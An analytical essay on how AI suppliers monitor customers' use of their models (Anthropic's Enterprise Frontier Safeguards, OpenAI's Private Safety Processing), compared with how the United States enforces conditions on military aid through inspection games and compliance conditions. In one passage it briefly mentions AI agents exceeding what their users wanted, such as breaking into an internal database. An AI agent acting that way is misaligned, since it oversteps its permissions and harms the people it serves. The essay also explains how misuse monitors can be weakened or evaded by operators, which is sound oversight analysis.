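The supplier can also wait for somebody to complain. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a paper on how Congress supervises federal agencies, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared routine inspections to police patrols and complaints to fire alarms. They argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, because patrols spend much of their time where nothing is wrong and still miss violations. Under an alarm system, the people affected do most of the monitoring, and Congress hears about the violations those people care about.

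Complaints from people such as a family whose house was bombed can also reveal attacks that an inspector taking inventory in a weapons store wouldn't know about. The United States already accepts such complaints. DSCA says anyone may report a suspected violation by emailing it or the State Department.

In the inspection game, suppose 10 percent of breaches lead to a successful complaint, with the same penalty of 10. The supplier then needs to inspect only about 11 percent of the time, but the breach rate doesn't change. If more than 20 percent of breaches lead to a successful complaint, the operator has no reason to breach even without inspections.

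A principal can often learn what its agent is doing from the press, the agent's domestic rivals, or independent auditors, but Biddle argues that suppliers of military aid can rarely rely on these sources. In many countries that receive American military aid, the press has little freedom, the government has repressed its rivals or made them its accomplices, and the only trustworthy auditors would be Americans. The chance of a successful complaint is then close to zero, and the supplier must again inspect 20 percent of the time.

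Biddle's argument applies less to recipients with a free press, but the people they harm may live on the other side of a front line. The supplier has reason to doubt complaints from enemy territory, because an enemy would complain whether or not the recipient had broken the rules. Checking such a complaint may also require access that nobody has.

When complaints fail, the supplier needs people in the recipient country. During the Korean War, American advisers controlled South Korean units' budgets so that officers couldn't divert money to the black market. The advisers also reported on how the units behaved. Most aid programmes are meant to keep the American presence small, which leaves few people to do this checking.

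Someone also has to act on what inspectors and complainants report. The State Department is responsible for investigating suspected violations and reporting them to Congress, but it relies mainly on the Pentagon to spot them. In February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 incidents that might be violations, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). GAO found that the State Department lacked the guidance to ensure it reported violations to Congress as the law requires, so Congress might consider banning further transfers without knowing which recipients had broken their agreements.

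In the game, if only half of the breaches inspectors found led to a penalty, the supplier would have to inspect 40 percent of the time instead of 20 to deter the operator. If fewer than one in five led to a penalty, even constant inspection would not be enough.

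## Monitoring operators of AI models

An AI company that hosts its model can see far more than an arms inspector who counts missiles in a store, because every request passes through the company's servers. But businesses put trade secrets, patient records and legal advice into their requests, and many restrict who may keep copies. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both looked for ways to find patterns of misuse without their own staff reading customers' requests.

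### Why one request reveals so little

A person might ask a model about a weakness in a company's software, then ask in later conversations about remote access and what security tools can detect. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters a similar example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). An engineer at a utility might have good reason to ask any of these questions.

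Suppose there are 10,000 honest accounts and one attacker's, and a tenth of the honest accounts ask each of the three questions. About 1,000 honest accounts ask about a weakness, so an account that asks about one has only a 0.1 percent chance of being the attacker's. If honest people's questions are unrelated, about ten honest accounts ask all three, and the chance that an account asking all three is the attacker's rises to 9 percent. But security engineers tend to ask all three. If 100 honest accounts do so, the chance is only 1 percent, and somebody has to look more closely at the account before acting.

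A supplier can make this comparison only if it has a record of the earlier questions. It could keep a label for each request and discard the text. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety filters even for customers with zero data retention. But a label records only what the software was set to detect at the time, so a supplier that later learns of a new kind of attack can't search the old requests for it.

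Some patterns are also visible only in the text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone sending hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, hoping that one will work. In September, Anthropic described a larger operation that targeted about 50 organisations. The attackers used several AI agents that divided up the tasks and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

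Thieves have also used a customer's stolen key to attack that customer's own systems, staff or clients. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

### From 30-day retention to records held by the customer

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all prompts and responses for its Mythos and Fable models. The rule affected businesses that had been using Claude with zero data retention. Consumers noticed no change, because the company already kept their conversations.

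Anthropic tried to limit what its staff could do with the records. By default, nobody there could read them. If software flagged a record, a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each time they did. The company deleted the records after 30 days unless its software had flagged them or the law required it to keep them.

Many customers accepted the reasons for this but still found the models hard to use. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to tell its own customers, change its contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Some firms also have strict rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, these firms wanted their own trained and cleared staff to do any review.

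In its August risk report, Anthropic called data retention essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests, but predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt the same policy. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models.

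On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), under which customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest American banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that these customers were large buyers who had chosen to take part, and that Anthropic had argued for keeping records for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why that should be 30 days.

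Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's cloud business, AWS, can do so until 31 December, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic therefore exempted some of its largest customers for months from a safeguard it had just called essential. These customers were probably less likely than most to misuse the models themselves, but thieves could still steal their keys.

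EFS opened in public beta on 23 November. The 30-day rule still applies, but an eligible customer can now meet it without leaving the records with Anthropic.

### What happens to a request under EFS

Suppose an analyst at a bank sends a prompt to Fable 5.2. The usual filters check it as it arrives, and the model answers. The system then writes an encrypted record to storage that the bank rents from its cloud provider, and promptly deletes its temporary copies. The bank holds the encryption keys and controls and logs access to the records. It also pays for the storage, although Anthropic does not charge for EFS itself.

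The record may include the model's reasoning as well as the prompt and response. It is sealed in a format that the bank's own staff can't read directly, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). Sealing presumably stops anyone from copying the reasoning to train a rival model. It also stops employees from browsing their colleagues' prompts.

Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored records for 15 minutes at a time. The software checks a rolling window of requests for signs of stolen passwords or keys and of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It can also detect AI agents that go beyond what their users wanted, for instance by breaking into an internal database. Anthropic didn't disclose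 the length of the window when it announced the system, so outsiders couldn't judge how slowly a campaign could unfold and still be detected.

If the software finds something, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. The alert lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged conversations, but not their text. The bank's security team collects the alert from its storage or through a software connection, investigates, and reports to Anthropic within seven days.

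It isn't clear what the team reads when it investigates. Abdullahi says it reviews the flagged conversations, but the stored copies are sealed. Perhaps the team can look up the identification numbers in logs that the bank's own applications keep. If a customer keeps no such logs, its reviewers may have little information to work with.

Anthropic gets an alert too, along with other metadata about the conversations (such as the category of a case) and the customer's report, but it can't open the conversations. For customers on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from several companies, and on Google's equivalent, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and all the data stays within its systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* adds that the cloud provider's staff can't read the conversations either.

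EFS doesn't cover everything a customer does with Claude. Files that a customer uploads for repeated use, for example, stay with Anthropic until they expire or somebody deletes them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* warns customers not to rely on the system to block features that fall outside the arrangement. A bank could therefore believe that Anthropic holds none of its data while one of its programmers is uploading client files.

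### OpenAI's version

OpenAI currently checks each interaction separately for customers with zero data retention. In August, OpenAI began testing an additional check called Private Safety Processing, which compares related interactions. Customers keep the content on infrastructure they control. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

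| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic by default | The customer | The customer |
| Who can read flagged content | Approved reviewers at Anthropic, or at AWS for Bedrock customers | The customer | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
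| What the AI company learns | The content of flagged conversations, when it stores them | An alert, metadata and the customer's report | The category and severity of the alert |

OpenAI can still act against a customer based on an alert. The customer can then appeal by handing over the relevant conversations, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Honest customers can clear themselves this way, but they may have to choose between keeping their access and keeping information confidential. A law firm, for example, might not be free to disclose a client's papers even if they would prove that the firm had done nothing wrong.

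OpenAI has been less willing to stop monitoring how customers use the models it trained to refuse less. When it released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders in April, it warned that zero data retention might not be fully available for such models, especially when customers use them through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about the user and the purpose (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). The policy is sensible because filters stop little at that level of access, so the supplier has to rely more on noticing misuse.

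OpenAI is also running early tests of private inference, which would go further than zero data retention. It would hide the prompt and the response from the company even during processing, Metz reports. Safety filters might still be able to run inside the protected system, but OpenAI would see only their output, making it harder for the company or anyone else to tell whether the filters had made a mistake.

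### Who has reason to act on an alert

Suppose a thief uses an API key stolen from a bank. The bank's security team has a strong reason to act because the bank is a victim, and it can cancel the key at once. It can also ask the key's owner whether the requests were genuine, which Anthropic can't easily do. The customer is therefore the right reader for this alert, as long as it reads the alert in time, since seven days is a long time to leave a thief with a working key. Anthropic also knows about the alert, so it can phone the bank or suspend access without reading any of the conversations. If Anthropic suspends access by mistake, the bank loses the use of one key for a few hours.

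A water utility with a single engineer might not open the alert for days. Such a utility would probably be safer under ordinary retention, with Anthropic's reviewers reading what the software flags. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reported that the June policy remained in place for customers outside the enterprise scheme. Even within EFS, customers have to opt in to fully automated review, so a small operator could keep human review by Anthropic.

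A rogue employee is a harder case because the bank's interest depends on what the employee is doing. If a trader uses the model to steal from clients, the security team will want to stop it. But if a manager uses it to break into a competitor's systems and the bank benefits, other managers may prefer not to know. The person who reads the alerts might also be the rogue employee, or work for them. A customer can reduce this danger by sending each alert to two departments that don't report to the same manager, such as security and legal compliance.

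Anthropic has had a similar problem with its own contractors. In April 2026 it confirmed that a few people at companies that label data for it had exploited a flaw to obtain a key. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. The route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, so almost all of the delay was in detection.

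Metadata helps the supplier a little with rogue employees. If one customer closes every case within minutes and calls each one a false alarm, Anthropic can ask why. It could also insist on hearing from a second person at the company, but it can't tell from the metadata whether the explanation is true.

When the operator is itself the wrongdoer, EFS sends the alert to the people with the most reason to hide it, who also learn that they have been detected. They can report that the activity was an authorised test. An honest security team would report the same after a real test, so the report doesn't help the supplier tell honest operators from dishonest ones. The operator also controls the stored evidence. In the inspection game, a breach has to lead to a penalty often enough to deter the operator, and an alert that only the wrongdoer investigates makes a penalty only slightly more likely.

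The supplier can still learn something from repeated alerts. Suppose 1 percent of utilities are wrongdoers, and that in any month the software flags 80 percent of wrongdoers and 5 percent of honest utilities. After one alert, the probability that a utility is a wrongdoer is 14 percent. After alerts in three consecutive months it is 98 percent, if honest utilities flagged in one month are no more likely than other honest utilities to be flagged in the next. That condition would often not hold, because a utility that tests its own defences every month might set off an alert each time, and a firm that sells penetration tests certainly would.

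Repeated alerts can justify asking a utility for an explanation, or lowering its level of access until it gives one, but they are weak grounds for an accusation. Under the June policy, Anthropic's reviewers could have read the flagged conversations and judged for themselves. Moving the records to the customer greatly weakens monitoring when the customer is the culprit, but only slightly when the customer is the victim.

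This may be a reasonable trade-off when the operator is a large regulated bank, which has much to lose from using Claude to attack others and already answers to outside examiners. It would be a poor one when the operator is a little-known firm with access to a model that writes exploits.

### Closed government networks and the Minab strike

A supplier learns even less when a government runs the model on a closed network. With Claude Gov, Anthropic could not see the Department of War's prompts or the risk scores assigned to them, so it has no records of its own to consult if something goes wrong.

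During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The American military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir. Maven helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and reportedly ran Claude at the time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Press accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran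 war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

Nobody has publicly established whether Claude handled any information about the school, what it produced if it did, or whether an analyst checked the result. Old intelligence could have misled a model that worked as intended, and an analyst could also have trusted the model too much. Claude might also have had nothing to do with this target. Amodei's answer isn't evidence either way, because he would presumably have had to give the same answer whatever Claude had done.

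People who can read the military's records have the best chance of finding out. They would need to know which version of the model was running, what queries Maven sent it, what outputs it returned, and what the analysts did next. Anthropic's engineers could help interpret an output, but only if the department showed it to them.

An alert system like EFS might not have helped. It checks for signs of misuse, and a request to summarise intelligence about a building would look the same whether the intelligence was current or ten years old. If the strike was a mistake, perhaps nobody broke the supplier's terms.

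### How well the monitoring works

Neither Anthropic's announcement of EFS nor OpenAI's announcement of Private Safety Processing gives detection or false-alarm rates. In September, Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* noted that outsiders would have to wait for wider use to judge whether EFS detected abuse and kept false alarms down.

The rates matter a great deal to a supplier that can't read the conversations. Suppose that thieves hold keys from 20 of 1,000 customers, and that the software detects 80 percent of these cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other customers. It then produces 16 correct alerts and 49 false ones. If the supplier suspended every flagged customer, about 75 percent of the suspensions would be mistaken. If the software wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the other customers, about 38 percent would be.

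Anthropic publishes counts of the misuse it has caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The bans are good evidence that monitoring catches some attackers, but we can't tell from them what share it catches, because nobody knows how many Anthropic missed.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving the company's less capable models. It found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which Anthropic says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may well be the reason, but Fable 5 had been on general release for less than three months by the end of that period, and the report would not include attackers who avoided detection.

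Suppliers could run drills to measure detection rates directly. A customer could let a trusted team imitate a thief using a stolen key, without warning the people who read the alerts. If the software detected 40 of 50 such drills, its true detection rate for that kind of theft would probably be between about 67 and 89 percent. Some customers seem willing to help, since Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested EFS before the public beta.

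False alarms are easier to count, because customers already tell Anthropic what they found. Anthropic could publish the share of Safety Cases that customers judged harmless. This figure would be too high if some customers hid real misuse, but new customers could still use it to estimate how many people they need to handle the alerts.

### Remedies and what they cost

An outside auditor could read a random sample of the cases that operators closed as harmless. Suppose a dishonest operator falsely closes 20 cases as harmless in a year. If the auditor reads one case in a hundred, it has an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If it reads one in ten, the chance is 88 percent. The auditor also has to recognise a false explanation, for example by asking the supposed client whether it ordered a penetration test.

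Banks that didn't want Anthropic to read their data would probably object to an auditor too. They would more easily accept an auditor that already examines them for a regulator than a new company. If the operator chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. For a closed military network, the obvious choice is an inspector general with the right security clearance. The inspector general could compare the model's records with what the military did, but the public would have to trust one part of the government to examine another.

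Before the EFS beta, AWS had a similar role for customers who used Fable through Bedrock. It kept their traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff could review what the software flagged, but it shared none of the content with Anthropic. It could also suspend a customer that didn't answer its questions. AWS had less reason than the customer to hide misuse, although it might not have wanted to lose the customer's business. Under EFS, AWS no longer reviews this traffic either.

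Sealed logs would keep the records private unless there was a serious incident. The operator would store them, and each day its system would send the supplier a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the records. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the text, but it would no longer match the records if anyone altered or deleted one. After an incident, a court or an investigator that both sides had named in advance could open the records and check them against the fingerprints.

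Sealed logs would suit cases like Minab, where the operator has secrets to protect and the supplier can't answer basic questions. The logs would have to be kept for much longer than 30 days, since the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings almost nine months after the war began. An archive of everything military analysts had asked about their targets would also be very valuable to foreign spies. And sealed logs don't prevent harm or reveal misuse that isn't discovered some other way.

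Privacy-preserving statistics could show how common misuse is without exposing any one customer. Suppose a supplier wants to know how many of 1,000 alerts were real misuse, but customers might be embarrassed to admit it. Each customer tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, the customer answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the customer tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Because some "yes" answers are decided by the coin, a "yes" doesn't prove that the customer's alert was real misuse.

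If 30 percent answer "yes", the supplier can subtract the 25 percent that it expects from the second toss. The other 5 percent come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 10 percent of the alerts were real. The method makes this estimate less precise, and with 1,000 answers the true figure could easily be from 4 to 16 percent. The method also can't identify a wrongdoer, so it helps a supplier to improve its software but not to decide whom to cut off.

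A duty to report back is the least burdensome remedy, and EFS already has one. It is most useful against neglect, because the supplier can see from a missed deadline that the alerts may be going unread. It helps against a dishonest operator only if the report contains something difficult to invent. For example, a testing firm could name the client who authorised the work, and a utility could identify the machine it was testing. Providing this evidence takes up honest staff's time, so the supplier should ask for it only in serious cases and accept a one-line answer in the rest.

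## Rewards, threats and cutting off supply

A supplier that discovers a breach can overlook it, take something away from the operator, or stop supplying altogether. The operator's behaviour depends on which of these it expects, whatever the contract's terms. For decades the United States has threatened to withdraw aid from armed allies, often without much effect, and Biddle offers an explanation.

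### Why threats to stop military aid often fail

Biddle argues that military aid combines the conditions under which delegation works worst. The United States and its ally have very different interests, few people monitor the ally, and no court can enforce the bargain. The United States can't sue an ally whose army stays weak, as a homeowner could sue a builder who took the money and left.

Money does little to close the interest gap. Rulers who fear a coup buy off their officers, involve them in crimes so that the officers would fall with the regime, or weaken the army by setting up rival commands. They welcome weapons and cash, which they can hand out as favours, but Biddle doubts that any American reward or threat could outweigh the danger these rulers see in a skilled, independent army.

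Even a ruler who might respond to threats has reason to doubt the supplier, because of what Biddle calls a dual-commitment problem. A supplier that attaches conditions to aid threatens to stop if the ally shirks and promises to continue if the ally does the work, but making the threat firmer weakens the promise. A ruler who reforms the army risks a coup and needs to know that the United States will help if one comes. Public threats often turn American opinion against the ally, as happened with Pakistan, so the ruler may expect the United States to take the benefits of reform and then leave.

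Reassurance, by contrast, weakens an allied ruler's incentive to improve the army. To win support for aid, an administration tells Congress and the public that the ally's survival is vital to American security. The ruler can then conclude that the Americans will keep paying, and will fight the insurgents themselves if necessary, whether or not the army improves.

An AI supplier has a milder version of this problem. Anthropic's right to end a customer's access at its sole discretion makes its threats more believable and its promise of continued access less believable. A supplier that assured water utilities it would never leave them undefended would find it harder to make a believable threat to cut them off.

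### The compliance condition

Suppose an operator gains g by cheating. The supplier catches it with probability p and then cuts off a supply worth V. The operator complies if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

pV ≥ g.

Suppose the operator gains g = 10 from cheating, the supply is worth V = 60, and the chance of being caught is p = 0.25. The operator complies because its expected loss from cheating is 15. If a rival supplier offers a substitute worth 30, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and the operator cheats. Any substitute worth more than 20 has the same effect. With the substitute worth 30, the first supplier would have to catch a third of all cheating to restore compliance, up from a sixth without a rival. Iraq could similarly use support from either the United States or Iran to weaken the other's threat to withdraw support.

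Biddle's problem fits the same formula. Let c be the chance that the supplier would cut off an operator it caught, and k the chance that it would keep supplying one that complied. If the supplier treats an operator it forgives like one that complied, an operator that cheats loses pckV on average.

| Supplier's reputation | Chance of cutting off a cheat it catches (c) | Chance of supplying an operator that complies (k) | Expected loss from cheating | Does the operator comply? |
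|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 100% | 9.0 | No |
| Mixed | 80% | 80% | 9.6 | No |
| Harsh | 100% | 60% | 9.0 | No |
| Predictable | 90% | 90% | 12.2 | Yes |

The lenient, mixed and harsh suppliers differ only in how they balance the threat against the promise, and no such balance is enough in this example. The supplier has to make one more believable without weakening the other. Publishing the exact grounds for cutting off supply may help, because the operator would then know both what would end its supply and what wouldn't.

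### Whether the supplier would carry out the threat

For its threat to be believable, the supplier must also prefer cutting off the operator to continuing to supply it. Suppose the supplier earns 8 a year from an operator whose cheating costs it 5. It would make 3 by continuing and nothing by cutting the operator off, so it would continue, and an operator that can work this out will ignore the threat. But if four other operators would start cheating after seeing this one go unpunished, each costing the supplier 2, continuing would leave the supplier with −5, so it would cut off the first operator. A threat is therefore more believable from a supplier with many customers who can see what it does than from one that depends on a single large buyer.

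CSIS's *Smart Conditions* similarly compares how vulnerable donors and recipients were. It reports that behaviour changed in Sierra Leone in 2007, where the recipient was highly vulnerable and the donor, Britain, was not. Results were mixed in El Salvador, where both sides were highly vulnerable. Egypt between 2011 and 2013 was the hardest kind of case, because the donor was vulnerable and the recipient was much less so.

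*The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) studies the case where the relationship continues indefinitely. In its model, a government relies on a local ruler to prevent disturbances such as riots or attacks. In each period, the ruler decides whether to make a burdensome effort. The government sees how bad the disturbances are but not how hard the ruler tried, and they can be bad even when the ruler tried hard. The government can also control the disturbances itself, using as much force as it likes. Force beyond the minimum hurts both sides and does not directly help restore order.

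If the government and the ruler dealt with each other only once, the ruler would make no effort, so the government would intervene with minimal force. In a continuing relationship, they can do better. The government leaves the ruler alone until a disturbance exceeds some threshold, then intervenes with a fixed amount of extra force. The intervention ends at a random time, and the ruler gets another chance.

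Once this cycle has begun, the ruler always makes the effort when left in charge. The government therefore knows that every later intervention punishes a ruler who has done nothing wrong. It still has to intervene, because a ruler who expected forgiveness for bad luck would stop making the effort.

A government that could bind itself in advance would make its interventions permanent, because that is the most frightening threat. Without such a commitment, it would eventually stop using extra force, which is a burden with no direct benefit. It will take on that burden only if the ruler then rewards it by cooperating again. If it failed to punish, the ruler would permanently stop making an effort. Harsher interventions also have to be shorter, or the government wouldn't carry them out. Beyond a certain point, extra force shortens the punishment so much that the ruler suffers less overall.

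In Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, interventions become harsher, shorter and more frequent if effort becomes more burdensome for the ruler. They become harsher but less frequent if force becomes less burdensome for the government, or if disturbances do it more harm. The paper illustrates the model with the early Roman Empire, the Chechen wars and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but does not test it against them.

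An AI supplier is in much the same position when it can see that a thief has used a utility's key but not how carefully the utility guarded it. Suppose careful guarding costs the utility 10 a month and reduces the monthly chance of a theft from 25 to 5 percent. Suspending the utility after each theft, at a cost to it of 50, is just enough to make it careful, since guarding the key carefully saves it an average of 20 percent of 50, or 10, a month. But the supplier would still suspend a careful utility about once every 20 months.

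The supplier could instead punish only serious thefts. If a careless utility suffers one in 11 percent of months and a careful utility in 1 percent, the penalty has to be 100, but the careful utility faces it on average only once in 100 months, so its average loss from suspensions falls from 2.5 to 1 a month. Rare, heavy penalties are fairer to careful operators, provided the supplier is willing to impose them on a customer that was probably unlucky.

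Padró i Miquel and Yared helped develop the theory that *Proxy Wars* (Berman and Lake, 2019) applies to nine cases. The United States is the principal in six: South Korea, Colombia, El Salvador, Pakistan, Yemen and Iraq. Israel is the principal in two, one covering Lebanon and Gaza and the other the Palestinian Authority. The ninth is Denmark under German occupation.

Berman and Lake conclude that local agents typically comply when the principal fits its rewards and punishments to the agents' domestic politics. When the threat to the principal grows, or the agent's costs rise, the principal offers stronger incentives and the agent works harder. If the interests of principal and agent are too far apart, the principal has to act directly or accept that control through an agent won't work. The project's researchers revised the theory during the project because they found it had to account for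 principals building up an agent's capacity, so the nine cases are a weaker test of it than nine new ones would be.

### Conditions and inducements

Suppliers disagree about whether to attach conditions to aid or to give it freely and hope for goodwill. The political scientist Walter Ladwig (2016), in *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency*, argues for strict conditions. His evidence comes from El Salvador's civil war, when the United States switched between the two approaches several times. The table is based on his account in Good Authority's *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016).

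| Period | American approach | What followed, according to Ladwig |
|---|---|---|
| Carter, from 1979 | Conditions, to protect reformers and secure elections | Fair success |
| Reagan, to 1983 | Inducements, to build the government's confidence | By 1983 the administration had to accept that the approach wasn't working. |
| Late 1983 to 1984 | Conditions, in an ultimatum that Vice President Bush delivered in secret | Political reform and the election of President Duarte |
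| Mid to late 1980s | Mostly inducements | Reform stopped and political violence returned. |
| Bush, to the early 1990s | Conditions | A fairly high degree of compliance with demands to negotiate with the rebels and prosecute the murderers of six Jesuit priests |

Ladwig found the same contrast elsewhere. The United States succeeded in the Philippines around 1950 using only conditions, but had no success in Vietnam before it sent ground troops, when it used almost only inducements. According to a review of his later book (NDU Press, 2018), clients almost always complied when aid came with conditions and never when it came with inducements alone.

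Ucko (2017), in *Article Review 69*, accepts that conditions give more leverage but questions how strongly the El Salvador case supports this. Only three of Ladwig's 16 episodes involved inducements. If inducements worked half the time, all three would still fail one time in eight. The episodes weren't independent, since the outcomes of earlier threats affected how believable later ones were. Washington may also have attached conditions when it expected them to work, and Ladwig himself says the Salvadoran government was desperate for aid.

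Ucko also points out that neither side was a single actor. Reagan's White House resisted the conditions that Congress wanted, while Salvadoran politicians struggled to control their own army. Late in the war, Washington put conditions on military aid but kept sending economic aid. It had also arranged to restore military aid if the rebels misbehaved, and did so after they shot down an American helicopter in 1991. The Salvadoran army then attacked the rebels so hard that it endangered the peace talks Washington wanted.

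A supplier can also get compliance with a bad demand. In 1984, American conditions forced El Salvador to adopt austerity measures, which Ucko considers unsuited to its fragile economy. Thousands protested, and the economy grew by only 1 percent between 1984 and 1989. This was a success by Ladwig's measure, because the government did what Washington asked.

Compliance did not win the war either. Biddle credits some $5 billion in American aid with keeping the Salvadoran government from falling, but says the war then settled into a stalemate that lasted until the Cold War ended and both sides were exhausted. A critic in War on the Rocks agrees that the American-backed campaign had little to do with breaking the stalemate. There is therefore fairly good evidence that conditions get clients to obey, but much weaker evidence that obeying achieves what the supplier wanted.

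Even a supplier with an army in the country often fails to get its way. *The Critical Ally* examined 460 requests that foreign forces made to local governments in Vietnam, Iraq, Sri Lanka, and Afghanistan (during both the Soviet and American interventions). The governments met about a third of the requests in full, met another third in part, and left the rest unfulfilled. When the foreign forces could carry out a policy alone, the local government tended to leave it to them if both sides wanted it. If the local government disliked the policy, it had a reason to take part so that the foreign forces didn't bypass it.

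Vague conditions on aid work little better than no conditions. In 2009, Congress made only about 10 percent of military aid to Pakistan depend on compliance with American goals. In 2011 it put conditions on all non-humanitarian aid, but Ladwig says they were so broad that Pakistan could always claim to be making progress. The Obama administration also cited national security to avoid suspending the aid. Ladwig recommends demands with measurable results and clear deadlines.

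South Korea is Biddle's best example of an army that really improved while its aid came with conditions. American commanders threatened to withdraw weapons and support from underperforming units, which they could do without abandoning the country. They took over the army's personnel policy in early 1951, so competent young officers could rise past the old factions. In 1953 American negotiators threatened to leave altogether if President Rhee rejected their position on the armistice. But the invasion had already given Rhee a strong reason to want a better army, so it's hard to tell how much the threats added.

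Biddle's account draws on a longer study, *Small Footprint, Small Payoff* by Biddle, Macdonald and Baker (2017), which concludes that aid has modest effects at best, and only when it is intrusive and conditional. Biddle judges results in Korea by advisers' reports and units' performance in battle. South Korean units held 59 percent of the front by January 1953, where they met 87 percent of all enemy probes and attacks and inflicted 50 percent of enemy casualties.

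These are much better measures than a count of trained soldiers, but they can be interpreted in more than one way. Units that met more than their share of the attacks may have been the enemy's preferred targets, perhaps because it thought they were weaker. The advisers' reports are less reliable because the advisers were partly assessing their own work. Biddle's evidence that aid goes to corrupt governments is also statistically weak, because the correlation is only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 and depends on assuming that 15 NATO members received essentially no such aid.

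For the Kurdish Peshmerga in Iraq, shared interests probably mattered more than pressure. Matt Cancian, a former Marine officer, surveyed 2,300 of them in 2017 and described the results in the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Does Building Partner Military Capacity Work?* (2020). About a third had no training, a third had trained with other Peshmerga, and a third with the Western coalition. Among those without coalition training, 17 percent said they hid when they came under fire. Fighters with coalition training were more confident, more likely to shoot back and less likely to hide.

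The survey relied on what fighters said about themselves, and the coalition may have trained units that were already better. Still, it suggests that aid can help a recipient that already wants to fight the same enemy. But two parties can share some interests and not others. Biddle said on the same programme that it was unclear how America's Kurdish allies would treat Sunni Arabs in Syria. Similarly, a utility might be eager to repair its pumps but resent having to report every alert.

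### Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibited this, and on 15 August it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services.

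Microsoft did this without reading the ministry's data. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that customers' privacy ruled that out. Investigators used the company's own records, such as accounts and emails, and found evidence that supported parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access, and in effect the company relied on others to alert it to the problem.

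The cut-off was narrow. Smith said it did not affect Microsoft's work protecting Israel's cybersecurity. Microsoft acted seven weeks after the newspaper report, which is quick for a dispute with a government but would be very slow if the harm continued daily.

Under the compliance condition, the threat of losing Azure was probably a weak deterrent. Microsoft couldn't see what the unit stored, so it was unlikely to detect a breach unaided. The unit could also switch suppliers. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that it planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* reported that some of Israel's defence systems had moved to Amazon and Google by May 2026. Withdrawing ended Microsoft's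 part in the surveillance, but there is no public evidence that it stopped the surveillance itself.

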